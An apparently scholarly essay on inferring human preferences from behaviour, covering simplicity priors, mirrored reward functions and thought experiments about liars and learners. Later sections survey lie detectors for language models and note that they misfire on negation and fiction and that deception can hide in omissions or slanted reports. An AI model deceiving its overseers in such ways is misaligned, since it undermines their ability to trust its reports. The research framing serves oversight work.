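| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,024 to 1 | 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰ to 1 |

The last column shows why people who use simplicity priors seldom worry much about the choice of language. Changing the language may shift the starting odds by a fixed factor, but data soon outweighs it. The two hypotheses in the mirror pair predict the same data, so the shift remains however much data we collect.

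Much weaker odds would be enough for a helper who maximises expected value. Reversing the reward function reverses a policy's value, so at odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the intended reward function R, the expected value of a policy h is ⅔V(h, R) − ⅓V(h, R) = ⅓V(h, R). The policy that maximises this also maximises V(h, R), so the helper should serve R as fully as if it were certain. The same is true whenever R is more probable than its exact reverse.

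That depends on the language. Some software routines for optimisation only minimise, and a user who wants a maximum has to reverse the signs. In a language built around such a routine, "take the act with the lowest number" may be the shorter program, and the mirror pair may be the shorter pair. A researcher who switched to that language would reverse the verdict on the donor without having learned anything about him. The constant can therefore settle the matter in practice only if there is some reason to trust one language's idea of a short description of people. (Whether a physical brain would pay for a reversal as a description does is a separate question.)

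The full mirror also isn't alone. Let g be any reversible way of changing one reward function into another. Give the donor the reward function g(R) and a planner that first undoes g and then does what p would do. His policy is

p(g⁻¹(g(R))) = p(R) = π.

Reversing every sign is one choice of g. Another is to divide his life into ten areas, such as money, friends and food, and reverse the rewards in at least one of them. There are 1,023 ways to do this, and specifying one takes about 10 bits. If those bits are the only added complexity, each of these accounts starts with 1/1,024 of the intended pair's probability, but together they have almost as much as it does. The odds that his wishes run in the ordinary direction in any one area are then only about 3 to 1. The helper should still bet on the ordinary direction, but people are far more confident than this in such matters.

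### How long the intended pair is

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and the mirror is close in length to the intended pair, but it doesn't determine how far the intended pair is from the minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that this distance is large, so that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs over any account that people would call reasonable. Their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative. Kokotajlo accepted the theorem but argued against the conjecture.

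They first argue that describing a person's biases takes more information than it seems to. Recognising that anchoring exists is easy, but the intended planner would have to specify how strong it is for each person and each purchase, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong added that splitting behaviour into wants and biases feels simple because people have a built-in theory of mind, the ability to attribute wants and beliefs to others. A programmer would have to spell that ability out.

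Kokotajlo agreed that the intended pair is long, but pointed out that a person's behaviour is too. It comes from a messy brain in a varied world, so even the shortest program that generates it may be enormous. The conjecture is about the difference between the two lengths, so an argument from the complexity of biases is at best half complete.

Mindermann and Armstrong recognise this and address it in their next argument. They argue that even someone who knew a person's entire policy would have to make many further choices to settle on one account of what the person wants. They cite Joan Miller, who found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard axiom of rational choice. People disagreed about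 which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. People also assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. An account of what the donor wants would therefore depend partly on the culture and personality of whoever drew it up, and on how the question was put to them.

Kokotajlo replied that a pair can contain more information than the behaviour without being more complex than it. Many programs generate the donor's behaviour, so picking out any one of them, even the shortest, specifies more than the behaviour itself. Yet the complexity of the behaviour is defined as the length of that shortest program.

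Finally, they argue that people have tried for thousands of years to explain human rationality without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour. Economists' theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it treats every failure to reach an achievable goal as a sign that the person didn't want it. Kokotajlo replied that physicists haven't finished their work either, and this hardly shows that the laws of nature aren't the simplest account of events.

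One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper raised a related doubt in 2018. The draft stated the conjecture as a formal assumption that the shortest program for a person's behaviour and biases together is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour alone by more than five times a constant, C. The reviewer called this a strong assumption that the draft didn't justify, and thought the five looked contrived to make a proof work. The reviewer also wanted an upper limit on C, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. The authors' explanation of the assumption in their response convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. The published version doesn't contain the inequality. Neither of the other reviewers raised the point, though one complained that the paper made strong claims with few facts to support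 them. None of the three made Kokotajlo's comparison with physics.

### If the intended pair is the shortest

Kokotajlo called the possibility that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the person's policy the "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis". He said he didn't believe it, but he thought nothing in the paper ruled it out, and the theorem certainly doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, a degenerate pair would contain π, and π would contain the intended planner working on the intended reward function. A search that tried programs from shortest to longest would reach the intended pair first.

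The table gives invented lengths, in bits, for the donor. In the middle column, the hypothesis is true. In the last column, some other program, 800 bits long, generates his behaviour without referring to what he wants.

| Account of the donor | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| Intended pair | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mirror of the intended pair | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| No preferences | 1,012 | 812 |
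| Wants exactly what he does | 1,018 | 818 |
| Wants the opposite of whatever he does | 1,022 | 822 |

If the hypothesis is true, the intended pair gets about 99.9% of the probability that these five accounts share. If it's false, the account with no preferences is more than 10⁵⁶ times as probable as the intended pair, and a simplicity prior is misleading about what the donor wants. Whether the hypothesis is true therefore matters a great deal for the degenerate pairs, but the odds favoring the intended pair over its mirror are 1,024 to 1 in both columns.

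### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo's broader objection was that if degenerate pairs discredit Occam's razor for inferring wants, they should discredit it for physics too. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws that turn each state into the next. These explanations could also have degenerate pairs. The initial conditions might be an empty void, with a single law stating that the whole of history then happens, or they might be the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Each pair can be nearly as short as the shortest one by the same trick of reusing its program. Few philosophers of science would reject Occam's razor in physics on these grounds.

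Using the degenerate pairs in physics would also lead to bad advice. Kokotajlo imagined asking whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had been posted on the internet. To answer, a program changes the initial conditions, keeps the laws and works out what follows. With the void and its single law, changing the conditions has no effect, because the law produces the same history regardless. The program would therefore predict that posting the codes would have done no harm. The account of the donor that assigns him no preferences fails in the same way. A program using it would always predict that he would give the same amount as now, even if he didn't care what his friends thought.

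Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher thanked in the paper's acknowledgements, accepted part of this. He agreed that a search for the shortest conditions and laws would probably find something that couldn't answer "what if" questions. But he thought that if the search did find usable laws, it would be because the universe really does run on simple laws that stay the same whatever the starting state. He would be astonished if people's behaviour came from trying to maximise a reward function in their heads.

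Another reader gave what may be the best reason for treating the two cases differently. The laws of physics apply repeatedly, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of a state and the state that followed. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, but an observer sees only one policy and never the reward function. To learn the donor's planner as physicists learn laws, the observer would have to watch it work on other reward functions.

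Armstrong distinguished the problem from physics differently. He argued that physicists with unlimited intelligence and data would have solved their problem, whereas someone who could predict everything a person would ever do would still have to decide how to divide that behavior into wants and biases. Kokotajlo replied that physicists who knew every event in history would still want to separate laws from conditions to answer "what if" questions. They would, but they can often test such an answer by experiment, whereas no experiment distinguishes the donor from his mirror.

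Shah also argued that if there are N ways to split up a person's behaviour, all about as complex as the right one, the right one has only about a 1 in N chance of being the simplest. Kokotajlo objected that many of these alternatives would be the right theory with a small twist added, so a search for the simplest theory would find the right one first. This objection works against alternatives built by altering the intended pair, provided that the alteration makes the description longer in the chosen language. But a program that generates the donor's behaviour without mentioning wants isn't built that way, so it might well be shorter.

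### Biases as extra information

Armstrong replied that he wasn't particularly worried about the degenerate pairs, because two bits of information would rule them all out. He worried that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would fit the new information and take their place. Ruling those out would take more information, and by the time someone had supplied enough, they would have specified the intended pair by hand.

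He also offered a sharper version of the paper's argument. For any pair of planner and reward function, the bias function gives how much the person loses in each situation by not doing what is best by their own reward function. If the donor wants exactly what he does, or has no preferences, he loses nothing in any situation. If he wants the opposite of whatever he does, he loses the same amount at every step. The intended pair gives a much more complicated bias function, which has to count anchoring as a bias but not a willingness to pay more for better chocolate.

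A program that generates the intended pair can be extended cheaply to generate both the behaviour and this bias function. Up to a small constant, then,

K(intended pair) ≥ K(behaviour and bias function).

Armstrong compared this with compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture plus a second, complicated and largely unrelated one has to be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone. He concluded that the intended pair is more complex than the behaviour unless some simple procedure derives the bias function from the behaviour. Such a procedure would have to pick the right program from all those that generate the behaviour and are short enough to be candidates. Picking one from a million candidates takes about 20 extra bits.

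Kokotajlo answered that this begged the question. If his hypothesis is true, the second picture is related to the first, because the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the wants and the biases. In the last reply of their exchange, Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the behaviour. But he said that someone had to give a reason to believe in it, and that nobody having found one was evidence against it.

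That evidence is weak, because philosophers and economists would have failed to find the answer whether or not the hypothesis was true. If it is true, a simple procedure exists: find the shortest program that generates the donor's behaviour, read off its planner and reward function, and calculate the losses. But no general method can carry out the first step, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

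Kokotajlo gave no evidence for the hypothesis, however, and had his own reasons to doubt it. He expected better theories of the brain to introduce new concepts, and thought that the simplest program for a person's behaviour would then have many parts that didn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would have to argue about which parts a helpful AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. He suspected that some of these arguments might never end. Like Shah's doubt about a reward function in the head, these reasons make the conjecture more likely to be true, though the paper's arguments don't establish it.

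Armstrong restated his case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He wrote that preferences and biases together contain more information than a person's full policy, and that normative assumptions have to supply the rest. If an AI already understood human concepts, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong replied that it wouldn't, but that it would probably come closer than other approaches. Another reader doubted the premise, since behaviour contains plenty of information too. Armstrong answered that "people are always fully rational" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases, which is the claim Kokotajlo had disputed. Full rationality is short to state, but the reward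 function that makes it fit has to contain the donor's entire behaviour, and the shortest way to write that behaviour down might be the intended pair.

Armstrong argued that even if everything else in his case failed, Occam's razor couldn't distinguish a pair from its mirror pair. Kokotajlo replied that any theory in any field has a twin made by reversing its parts so that the changes cancel out, so Armstrong's argument would make the razor useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that the razor works in other fields, which shows that this one is different. Both could be right about the twins, since a physicist can usually ignore them, as with the invisible angels, but the donor's friend can't.

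### Charging for running time

Kokotajlo thought that a speed prior might do better. It penalises programs for long running times as well as for length, which seems appropriate for a finite mind. Without such a penalty, the simplest program that produces a person's behaviour might be absurd. For example, a short program could simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out the person's whole policy, which the program then copies. Nobody's brain works that way, and a speed prior would penalise the program heavily because it would take an immense time to finish.

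In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider two measures of this kind. The first, which comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. The second adds the running time itself. The pair with no preferences does well on both measures because its planner runs the donor's policy once and ignores everything else.

The fully rational pair is slower. To find the act that scores 1, the greedy planner checks every act, and each check runs the policy again. With 100 possible acts this means 100 runs, which adds about 7 bits on Levin's measure. On the stricter measure it could add millions. The paper proposes letting the planner read the code of the reward function. If the planner detects that the code just rewards whatever some policy does, it can run that policy once and copy the result. The paper only sketches the proof of this,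 and the proof needs the extra assumption that planners can take code as input. Kokotajlo accepted that if the paper's argument worked, it would work for a speed prior too. But he thought the intended pair might be the best account by that measure even if it wasn't the shortest. Shah was no more hopeful about the speed prior than about the ordinary one.

Mindermann and Armstrong also reject other fixes. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't rule out the fully rational pair, whose planner is trivial, and limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't rule out the pair with no preferences. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex rules out both pairs, but not a mixture of them, such as one in which the donor has no preferences on weekdays and wants exactly what he does at weekends.

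None of this affects the mirror pair. Even if the two reversals doubled the running time, they would add only one bit on Levin's measure. The same remedy applies on the stricter measure. A planner that can read code can recognise the minus sign in front of the reward function and cancel it against its own before it starts.

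## A person who wants one thing, lies about it and fails at lying

The person in Armstrong's gift example wants the gift, tries to pretend otherwise and fails. A failed lie is hard to use as evidence because the person may end up telling the truth. If the tea drinker wanted tea and tried but failed to claim a preference for coffee, they would say "tea", just as an honest person would.

Armstrong didn't count how many stories of this kind fit the same behaviour, but a little arithmetic is enough. Give the person four traits, each worth +1 or −1:

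- w is what they want, +1 for tea and −1 for coffee.
- c is success in choosing, +1 if they pick the drink they want and −1 if they pick the other.
- i is intention in speaking, +1 if they mean to name the drink they want and −1 if they mean to name the other.
- e is success in speaking, +1 if they say what they meant to say and −1 if the opposite comes out.

The drink they pick is then w·c, and the drink they name is w·i·e. Of the sixteen combinations, "says tea, picks tea" fits only those with w·c = 1 and w·i·e = 1, so c and i·e must both equal w. For each value of w, two pairs of values for i and e give the right product, which leaves four combinations.

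| | w | c | i | e | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest drinker | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Wants tea, says so and takes it |
| Leaky liar | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | Wants tea, tries to say "coffee", says "tea" and takes tea |
| Bungler | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Wants coffee, tries to say so, says "tea" and takes tea |
| Trapped liar | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Wants coffee, says "tea" as a lie and takes tea |

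The honest drinker and the failed liar both want tea, so a friend can pour it without knowing which of them they are serving. The observed behaviour also rules out the most familiar kind of liar, who wants coffee, says "tea" to be polite and takes coffee once the host has left the room.

"They lied about what they wanted, and it didn't work" can mean two things. The truth may have slipped out, as with the leaky liar. Or the lie may have gone perfectly well and brought the liar something they didn't want. A guest who would love a coffee says "tea" because the host has just filled the teapot, and the host believes it and pours tea. The guest's speech succeeded, so e is +1, and the failure belongs under c. This is the trapped liar. The same sentence therefore describes one person who wants tea and another who wants coffee. (The guest may not have failed at all, if sparing the host some trouble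 mattered more than the coffee. The trait w covers only the drink.)

### Accidents and fixed failings

Suppose first that every failure is an accident, and that each statement or choice has a 10% chance of going wrong, whatever happened before. The honest drinker needs two successes per trial, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two liars each need one success and one failure, which has a probability of 0.09, and the bungler needs two failures, which has a probability of 0.01.

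Suppose instead that a failing is a fixed trait. The experimenter initially gives each failing a 10% chance, and someone who has it fails as reliably as other people succeed. The table shows the odds in favour of the honest drinker under both assumptions, without accounting for how common honest intentions are.

| Honest drinker against | Five trials, accidents | Five trials, fixed failings |
|---|---|---|
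| Leaky liar | 59,049 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Trapped liar | 59,049 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Bungler | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 81 to 1 |

A person who fails by accident has to fail twice in every trial, which becomes very unlikely over many trials. If the person's failings are fixed, they only had to be unusual once, before the experiment began, so the odds are still 81 to 1 after a thousand trials.

Biases such as anchoring persist through repeated trials in the same way. In *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong argues that a model complex enough to fit these biases is no simpler than one with complicated preferences. An observer could respond by penalising complexity in the planner more heavily than complexity in the reward function, which would count against the explanation that a person reliably chooses what they don't want. Armstrong objects that some preferences, such as those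 about cooking and music, really are complicated, and the observer would still have to account for them.

Failing consistently also requires knowledge. Someone who gets all 100 true-or-false questions wrong must know the subject, since a guesser would do so about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Reversing all the answers would give full marks. Getting every question wrong is easier with four options per question, because the candidate only needs to recognise one wrong option each time. The anti-rational planner has to find the worst option every time, which is harder.

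When tea and coffee are the only drinks on offer, a person who misses the one they want always lands on the other, which makes the bungler look less strange than they are. With ten drinks on the tray, a coffee lover whose tongue slips at random could name any of the other nine, and one whose hand slips at random could take any of the nine. Even if both slip in every trial, they will both land on tea only once in 81 trials on average. If the person still says "tea" and takes tea every time, something must be steering both failures towards tea, which requires information about where tea is and what it is called.

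The leaky liar needs some steering too, but that has an ordinary explanation, because a liar has the truth in mind while trying not to say it. It is much harder to think of an ordinary reason for the bungler's words and choices to agree. The anti-rational planner does explain the agreement, though not in an ordinary way. If tea is the drink the person likes least, that planner will make the person both say and choose tea.

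### Questions with known answers

An experimenter can measure i·e by asking questions whose answers are already known. Let t be +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The person's answer is t·i·e, so right answers mean that i·e is +1 and wrong ones mean that it is −1. If i·e is the same when the person talks about drinks, then

w = (drink named) × (i·e).

Someone who gets the facts right and says "tea" therefore wants tea. The test separates the honest drinker and the leaky liar from the bungler and the trapped liar. It can't tell the first two apart, because i·e is +1 for both, but they both want tea. The test could also have given the opposite result, since someone who reliably gives false answers and says "tea" probably wants coffee.

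The questions should be ones the guest might be tempted to lie about. Few people are tempted to lie about the capital of France, so an honest answer to that is little evidence of what the guest will tell the host. It would be better for the experimenter to check whether the guest poured their last cup down the sink, then ask them in front of the host whether they finished it.

The conclusion then depends on whether a person who tells the truth about facts also tells the truth about wants. Suppose the experimenter thinks there is a 95% chance of this, starts with even odds on tea and coffee, and ignores what the person picks. After enough correct answers about facts, if the person says "I want tea", there is a 95% chance that they want tea. Another thousand questions about cups and sinks won't raise that figure, because the remaining 5% is doubt about whether the person is also truthful about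 wants.

The trapped liar can still fit the results if they tell the truth about facts and lie only about wants. This exception makes the description of the person longer, so a simplicity prior counts against it. The experimenter can narrow the exception by asking what the person drank yesterday and what they will order at four o'clock. Each correct answer rules out more lies, until little more than the sentence "I want tea" could be false. The hypothesis then looks contrived, because the person lies only where nobody can check. But real liars also prefer claims that nobody can check, which weakens this objection.

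The full mirror pair doesn't need the exception, because its reversed reward function also covers answers to questions. If the intended person likes giving correct answers, the person in the mirror pair wants to give wrong ones and fails. That person is a leaky liar about facts, with i and e both −1 and i·e equal to +1. On drinks, the reversed reward function rewards both coffee and saying "coffee", so i is +1 and e is −1, which makes the same person a bungler.

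In the four-trait description, this person's intention changes from one topic to another, and the assumption that i·e carries over excludes them. The description with a planner and a reward function has no such change. It has only two minus signs, which add the same small amount of complexity whether there is one topic or fifty. So the carry-over assumption is what excludes the mirror pair.

### Getting the opposite of what you name

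In another test, the experimenter explains that anyone who names tea will get coffee, and anyone who names coffee will get tea. A person can treat the question in two ways under this rule.

If the four people in the table take the question as a request for information, they will all name w·i·e, which is tea for each of them, and be handed coffee. If they use the answer to get a drink, they will all say "coffee" and get w·c, which is also tea for each of them. The rule can show what a person is using the answer for, but it can't show which of the four they are.

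The test is more useful for detecting kinds of people who aren't in the table. Someone who says "tea" from habit will keep saying it and get coffee. Another possibility is a competent coffee lover who cares even more about passing for a tea drinker, and so has been choosing tea. Under the new rule, this person can say "tea" and drink coffee, with the rule as an excuse. A tea lover has to say "coffee" to get tea. If the person says "coffee" and gets tea in twenty trials, they are very unlikely to be the pretender, who would have been giving up both the preferred drink and the reputation every time.

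Saying "tea" throughout is harder to interpret. The person may be the pretender, a tea lover who won't say anything untrue even when it is only a way of ordering, or a tea lover who thinks the rule is a trick and so asks for tea. According to *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026), one reason experimental economists don't deceive their subjects is that people who suspect deception change their behaviour and undermine the experiment. Letting people watch the rule work on someone else first should help them believe it.

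Some anti-rational readings need an extra assumption to survive this test. If a coffee lover failed only when reaching for cups, they could now get coffee by saying "tea". If they say "coffee" instead, the theory needs a second failing, in ordering by word. But a theory in which the person plans anti-rationally about drinks, however they get them, explains both the cup and the order with one assumption. Under the full mirror, which needs no addition for the new rule, the person wants coffee, knows that saying "tea" would bring it, and says "coffee".

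### What an escape costs

In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, Armstrong describes a case where a test does seem hard to escape. A person bids for chocolate in an auction that rewards bidding what the chocolate is really worth to them. They bid €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark, but they bid €10 more if the announcer has just mentioned the number 60 and €10 less if the number was 0.

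The bidder may prefer milk chocolate and suffer from anchoring, or may be rational and enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. They may even prefer dark chocolate. The announcer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour". If those words raise the bid for milk by €10 and lower the bid for dark by €10, someone who values dark at €40 and milk at €30 will bid €30 for dark and €40 for milk. This bidder is not anti-rational. Armstrong counts six combinations of bias and preference that produce the same bids, so choosing among them takes about 2.6 bits of information.

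An experimenter might let the bidder choose which number the announcer mentions. A rational bidder who enjoys naming prices near that number should pick 0, so that they can enjoy naming a low price. A bidder who knows that they anchor on the number should pick the price they already had in mind, which leaves their bid unchanged. If the bidder picks 40 before bidding on milk chocolate, the rational explanation has to include an extra reward for picking numbers near one's own valuation when asked, which makes it look much more complicated than the explanation with a bias.

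Armstrong replied that it looks that way only because people already know so much about each other. They assume that bidders want money, treat one euro like another and are fairly good at keeping their euros. Without these assumptions, he thought, the rational explanation might still be simpler, and more so as the number of situations grows. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, however, the experimenter is right to count the extra reward against the rational explanation, because the reversed bidder, who hates chocolate and money and bids against both wishes, chooses the same number without any extra reward.

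### A lie detector trained on facts

Factual questions test whether someone is generally truthful. In *Using lying to detect human values* (March 2018), Armstrong proposed looking for signs of lying in the statement about values itself. People sometimes claim values they plainly don't have, and their grimaces and hesitations give them away. Armstrong started by asking why they would show any sign of lying when nobody could ever check what they value.

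His answer was that people have a model of their own values and use much the same model to interpret other people. Their values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about values triggers the same responses as lying about facts. *Humans interpreting humans* gives an example of how widely people share such models: somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you.

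He proposed training an AI to detect lies and misdirection about facts, where trainers can check the answers, and then giving it a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences. He said explicitly that this rests on a normative assumption, that lying about facts resembles lying about values. This assumption is close to the one behind the factual questions. Someone who accepts it no longer has to worry about the person in the mirror pair, who says "tea" without any sign of lying while failing to be honest.

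If the detector's examples of lies are statements that turned out false, it learns to estimate i·e, which separates tea lovers from coffee lovers in the table. If it learns the signs of an intention to deceive, it estimates i. It then passes the honest drinker and the bungler and catches both liars, but each pair contains one person who wants tea and one who wants coffee, so the result doesn't show which drink someone wants. An AI that assumed anyone caught lying wants the other drink would pour coffee for the leaky liar, who wants tea and has just said so. Armstrong's would-be liar about the gift is also a leaky liar.

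Detectors built for language models differ in the same way. The one in *How to catch an AI liar* asks a model a series of further questions after it has answered and classifies the responses. A commenter concluded that it was measuring whether the original prompt had put the model in a "lying mood", rather than whether the particular answer was a lie. By contrast, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* describes a model that was told to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works but replied that Shakespeare was widely regarded as one of the greatest writers in English. The detector scored that reply as honest, which is the verdict one would want for the leaky liar.

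### People who mean what they say and are wrong

A reader of *Using lying to detect human values* objected that someone who claims a value they obviously lack needn't be lying. In most cases he had seen, people truly believed they were kind or loved animals, and unconsciously ignored their own behaviour when it showed otherwise. Their i is +1 and their e is −1, but a detector would find no guilty hesitation.

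People also make honest mistakes about facts. *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* mentions a small nephew who muddles his account of the day, and a man who absent-mindedly gives his weight as 240 pounds when it is 140. Weighing the man would reveal his mistake, but no comparable check exists for someone who sincerely says they love animals. This is a serious objection and it limits what the detector can do, though a detector could still separate sincere error from pretence.

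The comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* include the case of a person who keeps saying and thinking that they are going out to buy milk, but keeps coming home with milk and sweets. One reader thought the person obviously wants the sweets, even if they haven't noticed, but might also be lying because they think a taste for sweets is low status. The person wants and buys the same things in either case, but a good lie detector might reveal whether they know they want the sweets.

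A speaker may also have nothing to be truthful about. *A short dialogue on comparability of values* compares asking which of two pleasures someone values more with asking whether a mile is heavier than an hour. People can answer the second question, or press a button labelled with an answer, but this doesn't make it meaningful. This is more worrying for the moral statements in Armstrong's proposed collection than for a choice between tea and coffee, where the person gets a drink and may or may not enjoy it. Armstrong acknowledged that he had been assuming human values were a single, definite object.

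Johannes Abeler and his co-authors combined data from 72 experimental studies in economics, psychology and sociology and found that people lie surprisingly little, which supports taking them at their word. The explanation that fitted the data best was that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. This is a reason to give both liars in the table a low starting probability, but not the bungler, who means to be honest.

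### Does lie detection carry over?

Armstrong's premise that bad liars give themselves away looks weaker in the laboratory than in everyday life. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports the common finding that people on average do no better than chance at telling lies from truth. A few groups, such as members of the US Secret Service, have done better, though some researchers attribute this to statistical artefacts. These results don't rule out cues that people miss but a machine could learn.

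How accurately programs detect lies depends heavily on how closely the test data resemble the training data. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) had people write true or false accounts of their weekend plans. A program using features of the language classified more than 80% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63% on an independent sample, even though those accounts were also about weekend plans.

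If such a detector errs equally often on truths and lies, a "truthful" verdict multiplies the odds that the person is honest by 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7. Twenty independent "truthful" verdicts would multiply them by about 42,000. But verdicts on twenty recordings of one person saying "tea" aren't independent. If the detector wrongly classifies the person's manner of speaking as honest once, it will probably do so every time.

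Opinions are closer to preferences than weekend plans are. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) tested a language model as a lie detector on opinions, memories and future intentions. A researcher can check a memory against a record, but generally has to take the speaker's word for which of two opinions is the real one. Training a detector on such labels therefore means assuming that people report their opinions correctly when asked to be honest.

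Lie detectors that read a language model's internal activity have also had trouble with preferences. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* trained one on true and false factual statements, using Mistral-7B, a small and now dated model. The detector recognised new lies well and mostly didn't trigger when the model expressed opinions, but it triggered quite consistently when the model said it had no personal preferences. It tended to react to negation in general. For the question "Do you like dogs?", it triggered on the answer "No" and not on "Yes". A detector with that flaw would flag a person's statement that they don't like coffee as a lie, but not their statement that they like tea.

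It also reacted to fiction and to correct answers in simple reasoning problems. Adding fiction to the training data stopped it from reacting to fiction, but not to the correct answers. The author suspected that it was detecting anything other than the recall of facts. If so, its lack of reaction to opinions may mean only that, as the author suggested, the model was repeating the most common opinions on the internet, much as it recalls facts.

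In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested transfer more directly. They studied lie detection in five settings and allowed only methods that work without labelled examples from the task. An AI judging statements about values would also lack such examples. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* warns that deception in long tasks may consist of omissions or slanted reports without any clearly false claim, which are harder to label and detect. Many polite statements about drinks are like this. "Tea would be lovely" may be true even if the speaker would have preferred coffee.

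*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes the test closest to what Armstrong needs. The researchers train detectors on one kind of lie and score them on others, including a model claiming the opposite of its established self-description. Only two of the four models have data for that kind. The researchers can score the detectors on it because they already have a self-description to compare with the claim. Any such description of the tea drinker would depend on believing what they say or do.

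## People whose choices change with practice

In 2017, a reader responding to Armstrong under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested a way to start working out what someone wants without assuming that they are competent. In the reader's example, a hungry toddler sits at a table with a cupcake and a cricket. The child looks at both, puts the cricket in their mouth and cries. The child faces the same choice many times, and by the fiftieth time they reliably eat the cupcake and smile.

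The reader had first thought of a chess program one move away from winning. If it makes the winning move, it presumably wants to win, but an observer who assumes nothing about its competence can call any move a blunder. So the reader suggested assuming only that people learn, meaning that when a situation recurs, they move towards what they want. Under this assumption, the child's change from cricket to cupcake suggests that the child prefers the cupcake, or something that follows from eating it. The child's first choice, rumbling stomach and tears aren't evidence either way.

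### The child who wants crickets

A simple learning rule shows what the assumption adds. Let q be the log-odds that the child takes the cupcake. After each trial,

new q = old q + λ × r × s.

Here r is the reward of what the child just ate, s is +1 for a cupcake and −1 for a cricket, and λ is the learning rate. With a positive λ, the child becomes more likely to repeat a choice that brought something they wanted and less likely to repeat one that didn't.

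Suppose the child wants cupcakes, so r is 1 for a cupcake and −1 for a cricket. Let λ be 0.15 and let q start at −3. Eating a cupcake adds 0.15 × 1 × 1 to q, and eating a cricket adds 0.15 × (−1) × (−1). Both equal 0.15, so q rises by the same amount each time, whichever the child eats.

In the mirror pair, the child wants crickets and learns to avoid them. The rewards change sign and λ becomes −0.15. A cupcake now adds (−0.15) × (−1) × 1 and a cricket adds (−0.15) × 1 × (−1), so each still adds 0.15. The table gives the probability that the child takes the cupcake.

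| Trial | Wants cupcakes, λ = 0.15 | Wants crickets, λ = −0.15 | Wants crickets, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.011 |
| 21 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| 31 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.00003 |

Fifty trials rule out the child in the last column, who wants crickets and gets better at finding them. The trials can't distinguish between the first two children, because both have the same learning curve. The learning assumption does distinguish between them, because it requires λ to be positive.

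The mirrored child is odd because they have to notice each time that the cricket was just what they wanted, and let that put them off the next one. Natural selection acts on what children eat, so it would not have removed such children for what they want. A child who wants poison but learns to avoid it survives as well as one who wants food and learns to find it.

### How much weaker is the assumption?

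Assuming that people learn is weaker than assuming that they choose well from the start. A person who starts badly and improves satisfies the weaker assumption, and so does a person who always chooses well, since they have nothing to correct.

The difference can change the conclusion. In the first twenty trials, the child in the first column eats about four cupcakes and sixteen crickets on average. An observer who used the noisy-choice rule with a fixed, positive β would conclude that the child prefers crickets. An observer who assumed learning would notice the rise from about one cupcake in the first ten trials to three in the next ten and lean toward cupcakes, though with so few trials the rise could easily be chance.

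However, the assumption that people learn is just as strong as the assumption that they are rational when the question is whether they want something or its opposite. The learning assumption is that practice moves people's choices towards what they want, and a critic who doubts that people choose what they want can doubt this as well.

The learning assumption is also sometimes false, or at least doubtful. Many people cough through their first cigarette but smoke regularly by the fiftieth. The assumption implies that they have learned they want to smoke, yet plenty of them say they want to stop. Someone whose first coffee was burnt may never order another, and so never find out that they would have liked it. The assumption works best when people try all the options, see the results quickly, and don't change what they want. If the child simply got bored with crickets, the curve would show a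 change in what the child wants rather than learning.

The tea drinker has picked tea in every trial, so there is no change to interpret. An experimenter could reasonably argue that after years of hot drinks, the tea drinker would have learned if they were getting the wrong one. But the experimenter would have to be confident that this learning happened before anyone was watching.

Even so, the learning assumption seems more plausible than full rationality for most people and most small recurring choices. Under this assumption, people can start out however confused and need very little insight.

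### Tears, smiles and loops

An observer who accepts the assumption can learn from the child's crying and smiling. Over fifty trials, the child eats about 21 crickets, crying after each, and 29 cupcakes, smiling after each. The child gradually stops choosing crickets and chooses cupcakes instead, so the observer can take tears as a sign of something unwanted. If the child then tries a pickled onion and cries, the observer can conclude that the onion was unwanted without running another fifty trials.

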